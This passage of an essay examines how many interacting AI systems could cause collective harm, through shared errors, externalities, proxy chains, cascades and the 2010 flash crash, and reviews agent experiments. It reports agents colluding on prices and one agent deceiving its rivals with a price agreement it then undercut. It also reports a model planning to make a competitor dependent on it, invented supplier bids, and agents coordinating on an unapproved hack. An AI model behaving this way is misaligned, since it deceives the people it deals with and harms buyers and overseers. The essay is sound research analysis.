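If two models are each wrong about 30% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, they will both be wrong about 13.2% of those claims. If both error rates fall to 10% while the correlation rises to 0.5, they will both be wrong about only 5.5%. Models with more correlated errors can therefore be safer, if they are accurate enough.

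Buying models from two suppliers is not much of a safeguard against shared errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with 15 open models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

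Deliberately choosing varied systems works somewhat better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their answers by testing how well a computer could compress two models' texts together. Groups of five chosen for variety made about 10% fewer errors by majority vote than other groups of equal ability. This gain is real but small, and it depends on somebody choosing the whole group, whereas in a credit market each lender chooses only its own system.

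Lenders have some reason to choose different models from one another. Kim and colleagues cite work by Manish Raghavan in which a firm may do better with a model that differs from its competitors' than with the most accurate one available. In their own simulation of a job market, however, employers hired the best applicants when they all used the latest models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

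The same simulation shows how shared judgements can shut people out. If 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants and their rankings were unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of these people were probably unsuited to the job. And when Kim and colleagues fixed the number of vacancies, applicants who got offers received more of them, and ended up in jobs they liked better, if employers used a single model.

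That consolation depends on the number of jobs being fixed, so that an employer that rejects one person has to hire another. A bank that rejects every loan applicant on a coast can buy government bonds instead, so shared errors can reduce total lending as well as change who gets it.

All of these studies measure mistakes on tasks with a right answer, but the first premise is about objectives that leave something out. Insurers with completely different models and uncorrelated errors would still stop insuring the same coast if they all had the same target for claims. The omission acts as a common bias. It comes from accounting practice and investors' expectations, not from anything the models share, so more varied AI models would not remove it, though more varied owners might. A public insurer or a cooperative with a duty to serve the town has a different target and could stay when the others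 leave.

### Costs that fall on others

Many systems can also do harm together without making any errors. Suppose each of 100 firms has an AI system that finds an action worth 1 to the firm, but each time a firm takes this action, each of the 100 firms loses 0.05. Acting leaves a firm 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 better off than holding back, whatever the others do, so all 100 firms act. Each gains 1 and loses 100 × 0.05 = 5, which leaves it 4 worse off than if nobody had acted.

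Until the twentieth firm acts, every firm that has acted is better off than when it started. Firms that hold back are slightly worse off, and they correctly conclude that acting would help them.

Better or more varied models would not help here, because each system is right about what benefits its owner. A charge of more than 0.95 for each action or an enforceable agreement would stop the behavior. Societies have used both remedies against pollution and overfishing, so this mechanism does not make disaster inevitable. But Manheim (2018) points out in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, citing the economist Elinor Ostrom, that people can coordinate only if they anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable way to settle it. Externalities are much older than AI, but AI might lead firms to find more such actions and their rivals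 to find them within days.

The costs in this example build up steadily, which at least gives people a chance to react. Manheim describes a harsher version in which everything seems fine up to a threshold. Each agent i pursues its own measure, xᵢ, while the result that everybody cares about is

a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T

where a is a constant, T is the threshold and Σxᵢ is the sum over all agents. Suppose T is 100 and there are 100 agents. If each sets its measure to 1, the result is a + 100. If each raises it by just 1%, the result drops to a − 101. Manheim's example is fishing in several regions. Each fleet sees only its local stock, and the whole population crashes once the total catch is too high.

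Manheim calls the general pattern accidental steering. Several agents, none of which could cause the problem alone, together push a system into conditions where the measures they optimise no longer track their goals. This is Goodhart's law with many optimisers instead of one, and testing each agent separately would not reveal it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system.

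### Proxies that feed on proxies

Systems often use other systems' outputs as data. In the coastal region, a flood model might estimate the town's risk, an insurer's system might turn the estimate into a premium, and the bank's system might use the premium to score mortgages. A rating agency might then use the mortgage scores to rate the town's debt, and the council's budgeting system might use the rating to decide how much to spend on repairs.

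This chain has five links between the real risk and the budget. If each stage has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the noise at each link is independent, the budget has a correlation of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, with the real risk. The square of a correlation is the share of variation explained, so each stage explains 81% of the variation in the next, but the real risk explains only about 35% of the variation in the budget.

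An auditor who compared any two neighbouring systems would find they agreed well. The auditor would have to compare the budget with the actual condition of the sea wall to discover how much information had been lost. This suggests that giving the later systems some direct measurements of the town would be a cheap remedy.

The noise may not be independent, which can make matters better or worse. It makes them worse when the system and its checker share errors. Kim and colleagues used language models to judge other models' answers, as developers often do to save money on human graders. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. A developer who trained a model on these grades would be optimising a proxy that was most inflated where the model shared the judge's errors.

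A system's outputs can also become its inputs. In an example that Manheim takes from the writer Cathy O'Neil, a system predicts more crime in areas with many minority residents. The police send more officers there, who record more crime. The new records go into the system's training data and appear to confirm the original prediction.

A feedback loop between two systems can quickly amplify their errors. Manheim describes a pair of simple pricing bots on Amazon that drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one bot always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 30% more than the first bot. Each round then multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287, and a $50 book passes $10 million after 49 rounds. Each rule is sensible when the other seller's price reflects what the book is worth, but here that price is only a response to the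 bot's own last price.

The textbook example also shows why many such failures stay harmless, since nobody had to buy the book and its price was obviously absurd. Manheim accepted in 2018 that such failures had so far been "minimally disruptive", which he attributed partly to how rudimentary the agents were, and he expected worse as they became more sophisticated. But a sophisticated agent would surely notice a textbook priced at $10 million, so greater capability should remove some of these loops even if it creates others. The crime example worries me more than the textbook one because nothing in its data looks absurd.

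### Cascades

In a cascade, one system's failure triggers failures in systems that depend on it. Suppose each failure triggers R others on average. One initial failure causes R more, those cause R², and so on, so the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. At R = 0.8, the total is 5. At R = 0.95, it is 20. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and there is a real chance that the failures continue until few vulnerable systems remain.

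The total rises steeply as R approaches 1, so small changes in individual systems can greatly change the expected damage. If four systems depend on each one that fails, and each of the four has a 20% chance of failing as a result, R is 0.8. If that chance rises to just under 24%, R becomes 0.95 and the expected damage quadruples. Shared errors could easily cause such a rise, because the conditions that broke the first system would already have weakened others like it. Running with less spare stock, as the building supplier's system does, could also cause one.

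A good record is also weak evidence that R is low. If the number of failures that each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, 39% of initial failures trigger no others even when R = 0.95. An operator could see several isolated faults in a row and wrongly conclude that the network was robust.

However, R can change. Engineers lower it with backup suppliers, reserves and switches that disconnect a faulty part, and people often improvise when a system fails. The formula also assumes that every failure can spread to systems that are still working, which stops being true in a large cascade. It is most useful for showing why the strength of the connections can matter more than the size of the first fault.

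### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped turn one large sale into a market-wide fall. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, dropped by nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, issued joint findings dated 30 September 2010, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

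Markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. An investment firm then set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) puts their value at over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

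Trading volume was a bad proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes regulators' findings on high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than before. They were passing the same contracts back and forth. A rule based only on volume would have treated this as a busy market that could take more sales, when real buyers were hard to find.

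Arbitrage traders, who try to profit from price gaps between equivalent assets, spread the decline to shares. They bought the falling futures and sold shares, so both had dropped by about 3% within a few minutes. The crash combined a misspecified objective with a cascade, and every participant was following a strategy that worked on normal days.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, disputed its role. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the firm said that its contracts made up only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day and that the market normally absorbed such sales easily. This is a fair point about normal days, but the daily total is a poor measure of how many buyers there were in the worst few minutes. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, also thought there was no single culprit.

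The recovery matters as much to the collapse argument as the fall does. Share prices recovered the same afternoon because the companies themselves had not changed. A town whose insurer, bank and building depot have left can't get them back that quickly.

Regulators responded by improving circuit breakers, rules that automatically stop trading after a large price move. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* notes that the market had had breakers since October 1988, but the 2010 crash did not trigger them. In June 2010, the SEC introduced a trading pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, and in September it extended the rule to about a thousand large companies and some exchange-traded products. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes a further mechanism, approved in May 2012, that prevents trades in a share after a large,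 sudden price move.

The same reform lowered the thresholds for halting trading across the whole market from falls of 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%. According to the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a 7% or 13% fall before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

Circuit breakers are good evidence that people can contain cascades once they understand them, although in this case they had to learn from a crash. Cascades are also unusually easy to contain in stock markets, because an exchange has a price to watch and the power to halt all trading, and a 15-minute pause does little harm. Nobody has comparable authority over all the systems that affect a coastal town, no single number shows that the town is in trouble, and a pause in lending or food deliveries would itself do harm.

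### What the four mechanisms leave out

Shared errors, externalities, chains of proxies and cascades can all arise among systems that only perform their assigned tasks. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, including some not covered here.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Covered by the four mechanisms? |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections transform the behaviour of the group | Yes, by shared errors and cascades |
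| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Partly, by loops between proxies |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour undesirable behaviour | No, though they help explain why flawed systems spread |
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception or failed bargains | No |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or are stuck with a mistaken threat | No |
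| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | No |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit agents and the connections between them | No |

Most of the omissions involve strategy. Agents may bluff, threaten, conspire or attack, as they do in Critch's flash war and in parts of the production web. Manheim's classification has a similar division, in which two types of failure, accidental steering and coordination failure, need no hostility. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in one another's way, as when researchers spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done. The other three types need an opponent who exploits the weaknesses of another system's model, feeds that system false or selected data, or takes control of the computer it runs on.

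The Hugging Face hack suggests that these dangers are not remote. Tieman and Markou note that hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and that few of them refused. This was emergent coordination and probably also shared error, since near-identical agents are likely to have the same gaps in their restraint.

The collapse scenario doesn't need any of this, but without it the four mechanisms are an incomplete guide to how badly many systems might behave. They also give an incomplete picture of the good that many systems might do. Hammond and colleagues say their own work almost entirely neglects the benefits of having many agents, such as greater robustness and help with cooperation. A list of ways for things to go wrong can't show whether the harms or the benefits will be larger.

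### The outages of November 2026

A week of technology failures in November 2026 shows how hard it is to recognise these mechanisms in practice. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) dates the first to 11 November, when Microsoft's email and other workplace tools failed around the world. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had problems the following Monday, as did Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency on Tuesday.

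The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the seven failures in seven days were linked or that an attacker had caused them. The companies also said there was no evidence of a link, and they gave different explanations. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and ruled out AI as the cause, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

Independent events can cluster by chance. If notable outages happened independently at an average rate of two a week (an invented figure), about one year in five would include a week with seven or more. Journalists also look harder for cases once a few have made the news. Otherwise, Marriott's customer sign-in problems might have received little attention.

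AI may have contributed indirectly to the disruptions. In October, it had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and organisations hurried to install the repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to "come back up" after this work. Senator Mark Warner also thought there was good reason to see the disruptions as an unintended result of making systems safer. If AI keeps finding flaws at this rate, thousands of organisations will have to change their software at the same time, and they could fail together even though their systems are otherwise unconnected.

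But this explanation goes well beyond the evidence when applied to the whole week. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft began installing its faulty fix over the summer, before the alert about PHP. The NSA said only that its network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance, which may or may not have included the repairs. Only one of the seven outages therefore has an official explanation that involves AI, and in that case the AI had worked as intended by finding the flaw.

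## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

Researchers can rerun a simulated fishery, market or company with the AI taken out, which they can't do with the week of the November outages. They choose each agent's goal and change one condition at a time. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether the errors of many systems combine, although some of the best-known failures came from agents that were simply bad at arithmetic.

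### Sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the experiment that later researchers most often repeat. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of one language model fish the same lake, which holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, it never recovers. Each agent's reward is its own catch over 12 months, and the instructions encourage neither greed nor cooperation.

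Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake holds 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty it in the third.

The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 8 of 15 runs across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios about grazing and river pollution. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never did, and most of those depleted the resource within about a month.

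Most of this overuse looks like incompetence. When a model had to choose a catch without a group to negotiate with, it chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Groups lasted four months longer on average when the agents' notes included a sentence saying how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. That reminder would help much less if the agents understood the consequences and didn't care. Agents that could not communicate overused the resource by about a fifth more than those that could.

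Piatti and colleagues also tested the effect of a bad objective. They let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth agent instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch fell by almost half. In one of the better runs, the newcomer overfished at first but cut back after the others talked to it.

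*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment and again found that large models could sustain the fishery without the reminder, while small ones could not. It also mixed a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and found that strong agents could lead weak ones to behave more sustainably. The evidence is thin, with only three runs per setting in the replication and five in the new experiments, but it counts against the third premise because interaction corrected errors here.

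### When the fish run short

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents make laws. The experiment used eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish a round, and any agent that ran out of both fish and savings had to leave for good. Agents proposed laws as short computer programs, which could cap catches, impose fines, move money or expel a member, and decided on them by majority vote.

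While fish were plentiful, the group lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving in 75% of runs with lawmaking, compared with 52.5% of runs without it. In 12 of the 15 matched pairs whose outcomes differed, the run with lawmaking did better. This is encouraging, but after a correction for testing several outcomes, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

In a second version, the lake shrank until its total supply over the game just matched what five agents needed. Only 5% of groups survived intact, with or without lawmaking. In a third, the lake ended up too small to feed everyone, and only one group in 40 survived intact, even with lawmaking. The agents often drafted laws to expel a member but passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named the member to be expelled. Most people would want an AI system to hesitate before expelling someone to starve, so it would be odd to call this a bad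 objective.

A reserve made a large difference. When the third version started with 100 units in a common treasury, 11 of 40 groups survived, ten of them with all five members. Letting the models reason for longer also saved 11 groups, but each survived by expelling someone. The agents and the lake were the same in each case, so nobody could have predicted from the agents' objectives alone which groups would survive.

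### Hundreds of agents

Five fishermen can persuade one another to cooperate, but this is harder in much larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such groups without letting the agents communicate. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games, with instructions to be selfish in some cases and to serve the group in others. The models turned each strategy into code, so playing hundreds against one another took little computation. In the final experiment, 512 simulated users each had an assistant, and the users tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more.

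| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Selfish share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% | 89% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 91% |
| Using a common resource | 91% | 15% | 81% |

In the first game, players lose more by contributing when the group is larger. Each player has one unit to keep or contribute, and contributions double before everyone shares them equally. A contributor in a group of 4 gets back 2/4 = 0.5 of their unit and loses the other half. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back only 2/64, or about 0.03. Selfish users earn more, others copy them, and contributions dwindle.

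The percentages make some outcomes sound worse than they are. Zero is the worst possible result in the game, which for the public good means that everybody keeps one unit instead of earning two. Welfare of 4% is therefore about 1.04 units a round, which is poor but hardly ruinous. The common resource is closer to a collapse. Players who manage it perfectly earn 42 units each over 20 rounds, while players at 15% welfare earn fewer than 10 because they use up most of the stock early.

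This is better evidence for the third premise than the 2024 fishery experiment, because the selfish strategies mostly did what their users asked, and the problem was what the users left out of their requests. But Willis and colleagues built a world with no reputations, conversation or punishment, where users care only about payoffs. They present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast, and say that large deployments will need institutions to support cooperation.

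### Prices above the competitive level

In pricing experiments, outsiders bear the cost. Two sellers repeatedly set prices for similar products. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is higher and maximises their combined profit.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied pricing algorithms that used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with each other. If one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, then both gradually returned to high prices.

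Language models arrive at collusive prices much faster than algorithms that need special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran 300-round markets between two GPT-4 agents. Each agent was told to maximise its owner's long-run profit. The agents could see past prices but could not send messages, and their instructions did not suggest collusion. One version of the instructions repeated the importance of profit, while another mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Each version led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs, and the first brought profits close to a monopolist's.

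The agents' notes often mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues tested whether this affected prices by resetting finished runs to an earlier round, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting the agent choose again. It chose substantially higher prices. The researchers report that their main results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

The effect is real, but its size varies a great deal. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found prices above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused instructions and 29% with the others. It then tested three remedies. The table gives average prices under the profit-focused instructions for a product that costs 1 to supply and has a monopoly price of 1.93 when there are two sellers.

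| Condition | Average price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 |

Each row is based on only seven runs, but the damages worked even though the agents never learned the rule and saw only their reduced profits. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a plain instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost, and varied agents were less successful than identical ones at keeping prices high. Variety among agents may therefore be more useful against collusion than against shared factual errors, where it does little.

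Seemingly technical choices can matter just as much. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller makes every sale. Conventional learning algorithms ended at competitive prices in 25 of 28 pairings, though some took millions of rounds. Language models that set a price every round after reading the full price history could keep prices high. Those that read a summary and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds drifted towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. A shop owner would probably choose the cheaper design without realising that the choice affects what customers pay.

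These experiments are the clearest support for the third premise. Each agent competently does what its owner wants, its objective doesn't include buyers' losses, and the two sellers' prices rise together instead of offsetting each other. But in Garra's market without intervention, buyers paid about 17% more than the competitive price. An increase of that size would justify involving a competition authority, though people survive much larger ones.

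Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite research by Adams, Fang and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. That finding is consistent with the experiments, but firms that already had the power to raise prices may have had more reason to buy the software.

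### Running a business against rivals

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents as business managers, gives them more freedom. In its benchmark Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent must manage stock, set prices, pay daily fees and deal with suppliers who may be hostile, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, lets several agents email, trade with and pay one another. The score is the final bank balance, so honesty and fair dealing count only if they raise it.

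In a contest in July 2026, the agents all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle to resell. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, to charge no less than $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. Sol's undercutting was dishonest, but it saved customers a cent a bottle compared with the agreed minimum.

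Newer models are not consistently better or worse in this respect. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models did, and that it also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

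That plan is relevant to Critch's production web, which doesn't explain how software for raising output comes to control its surroundings. Here, a model with no goal except money concluded on its own that controlling a rival would be profitable. But it made this plan in a game with no competition law or customers who could sue. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) similarly notes that Opus 5, which invented supplier bids and ignored refunds in the simulation, might behave differently in a live business.

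Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that choose the stock, suppliers and prices for seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Because the machines serve different offices, they provide little evidence about competition between agents.

Communication helped preserve the fishery, but it can also help sellers cheat buyers. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers, in which every model tested used the messaging channel to agree on price floors. The agents that talked in the fishery would themselves have suffered if the fish ran out, whereas the sellers' agreement came at the buyers' expense. Better cooperation between AI systems is therefore good for others only if the systems' objectives include those others' interests.

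### Well-behaved agents in teams

Agents may not need to be selfish to produce a bad result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In ten tasks, a team of AI consultants wrote a proposal for a client. One of these, which drew on Countrywide Financial's $355 million settlement over discriminatory lending, was about how a regional bank could grow and raise its margins. In two other tasks, a team wrote software. One program recommended news from a collection in which false stories attracted more views, and the other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

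With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agent at the business goal but worse on ethics. The ethics score was based on how well the agents followed the principles Anthropic trains its models on in the consultancy tasks, and on the number of false stories and missed sepsis cases in the software tasks. The table shows how much lower the team's ethics score was than the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

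| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Single agents refused harmful requests more often than teams did, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap between the two in the consultancy. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

The records suggest two causes. First, managers divided the job into narrow tasks, and an agent assigned only a financial projection did not consider who would be hurt. Second, when some agents with broader roles raised concerns, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Condorcet's argument that larger groups make better decisions assumes that every member's vote is counted, so it does not apply to these teams.

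Opus 4.5 did much better in two settings and no better in the third, so better training of individual models helps, but not reliably. OpenAI's models did not generally show the gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams struggled to send emails in the right format.

The agents in such studies may also not have been well aligned to begin with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form a misaligned group, but concedes that none of the experiments it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A more modest conclusion is that safety tests on one agent do not show how a team of agents will behave.

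Adding more agents with safety instructions does not reliably reduce harmful group behaviour. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations, using three models and 16 languages, that varied how many agents had such instructions. As that number rose, a measure of harmful group behaviour fell in eight languages, including English, and rose in the other eight, including Japanese. The safety instructions were given in prompts rather than through training, so the result may reflect how models interpret prompts more than it reflects their values.

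Many team failures come from ordinary mistakes. In a 2025 study, Mert Cemri and colleagues examined about 1,600 records of multi-agent systems. Shen and colleagues summarise the problems it found as poor specifications, coordination and checking of results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that misalignment between agents was a dominant category, but in that study the term covers agents that work at cross purposes or fail to share information, not agents with bad values. The same review recommends that researchers compare teams with strong single agents that have the same computing budget before crediting a team with collective intelligence. Claims of collective failure need the same comparison, and Shen and colleagues are unusual in making it.

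### What carries over to a real economy

In the original fishery, stronger models generally kept the fish alive for longer. This suggests that weaker models failed through incompetence rather than a bad objective, so the experiment provides little evidence about the collapse scenario. High prices seem different, because they persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and serve the agents' objective. Greater skill also doesn't guarantee cooperation, even where everyone would gain from it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed even when they would have lost nothing by coordinating.

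The games are also small and closed. Real sellers face courts and new competitors, and real towns have savings, insurance funds and neighbours who send help. Whenever researchers added a crude version of one of these protections, outcomes improved. The treasury saved fishing communities, while damages and a third seller lowered prices. These protections worked without giving the agents better objectives. An economy with all of them should be considerably harder to ruin than a simulated lake with five fishermen.

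But the fishing agents had an important advantage: they could see how many fish remained and use that number to decide when to stop. In the coastal region, no system measures the town's ability to rebuild, so even a cautious agent could not tell that this ability was declining. None of these experiments tests what happens when many competent agents slowly destroy something that their data does not cover and that they later turn out to need.

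Field cases are still small by comparison. Willis and colleagues mention AI companies' crawlers, programs that collect training data from websites, which competed so aggressively that they accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. This was an unplanned externality of many automated systems, but the harm was local and the sites' operators could hardly have missed it. The Hugging Face hack involved hundreds of agents, but they were coordinating an attack, which is a different problem from harm that accumulates through ordinary business.

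### A more direct test

An experiment closer to the scenario would simulate the coastal town, with separate agents for its banks, insurers, suppliers and regulator. Each agent would have a realistic target. The simulation would track the town's capacity to rebuild without showing it to the agents, lower it as credit, insurance and building supplies disappeared, and then introduce a storm. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's open-source market simulation, would be a reasonable starting point. Its customer and business agents can already search, negotiate and trade, and researchers can add new kinds of business.

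The researchers would first give every agent an objective that includes the town's ability to rebuild, as a baseline. Next they would remove that part from one agent at a time, and finally from all of them together. If D(i) is the lasting damage when only agent i has the leaky objective, and D(all) is the damage when every agent has it, the comparison to make is between

D(all) and D(1) + D(2) + … + D(n)

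Suppose each of four agents has a misspecified objective that, on its own, leaves 5 houses unrepaired a year after the storm. If all four together leave 20 houses unrepaired, the errors simply add together. If they leave 60, the errors amplify one another, and if they leave 8, most of the harm cancels out. A single run would prove little, so the researchers would need to test many storms and several different models.

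They should then repeat the experiment with a public reserve, with a regulator that can order insurers to stay, and with more capable models in the same jobs. They should also run it with human managers pursuing the same targets, because if the town did just as badly under them, replacing the AI would not save it.

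## Whether people would notice and correct the failures

The fourth premise is that people would fail to correct the errors in time, even though in a real town they can complain, vote, sue or set up a public insurer. In most of these experiments, nobody outside the simulation could step in when the fish ran low or prices rose.

To correct a failure, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to its cause, get enough people to agree on a remedy, and be able to carry it out. In the coastal region, a council member would have to see that the town was losing its ability to rebuild and work out that the targets of several separate systems were responsible. The council would then have to persuade the companies or the legislature to change those targets, and the town would still need insurers, lenders and builders who could work differently.

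If each step had an 80% chance of success, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. But people can try again, and with three independent attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79%. Trying again helps much less if every attempt fails for the same reason, for example because nobody measures what the town is losing.

### Noticing the harm

The figures people would normally check are the same ones the systems are improving. Something similar happened without AI in American police departments that used CompStat, a system for tracking crime and police activity, to inform decisions about promotion and pay. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) reports that cities became much safer at first, but that officers then began to misreport crimes or leave them out of the records. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews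 that the real fall was about 40%. People eventually caught the manipulation, but it was probably hard to spot because crime really had fallen.

Grue_Slinky, a writer on the forum LessWrong, raised three objections to Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay. The first is that people usually notice such problems quickly. The mathematician George Dantzig invented a method for solving optimisation problems in the 1940s and later used it to plan his diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever menu the computer produced. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. In the end he ate a common-sense diet. Grue_Slinky thinks this is typical, and that people try a new tool on everything, find out where it fails, and stop using it there before it does much damage.

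One reader replied that Dantzig could inspect the menu before eating anything, whereas a modern system may act before anybody sees its mistake. Another pointed out that Christiano's story is set in a world where AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it, so history offers no close precedent. That is fair, but it also makes the story hard to test in advance. The more important difference may be that a menu with 500 gallons of vinegar is obviously absurd, while a fall in loan defaults looks like good management.

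The second objection was that the problem should have begun to show by 2019, since so much machine learning was already in use. Readers offered biased algorithms as evidence that it had, since nobody has a good measure of fairness. They also cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that social media algorithms get more clicks by making people's views more extreme and so more predictable. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had replied to Russell that the company had changed this some time before. If LeCun was right, the case also supports Grue_Slinky's argument, because people noticed the harm and did something about it.

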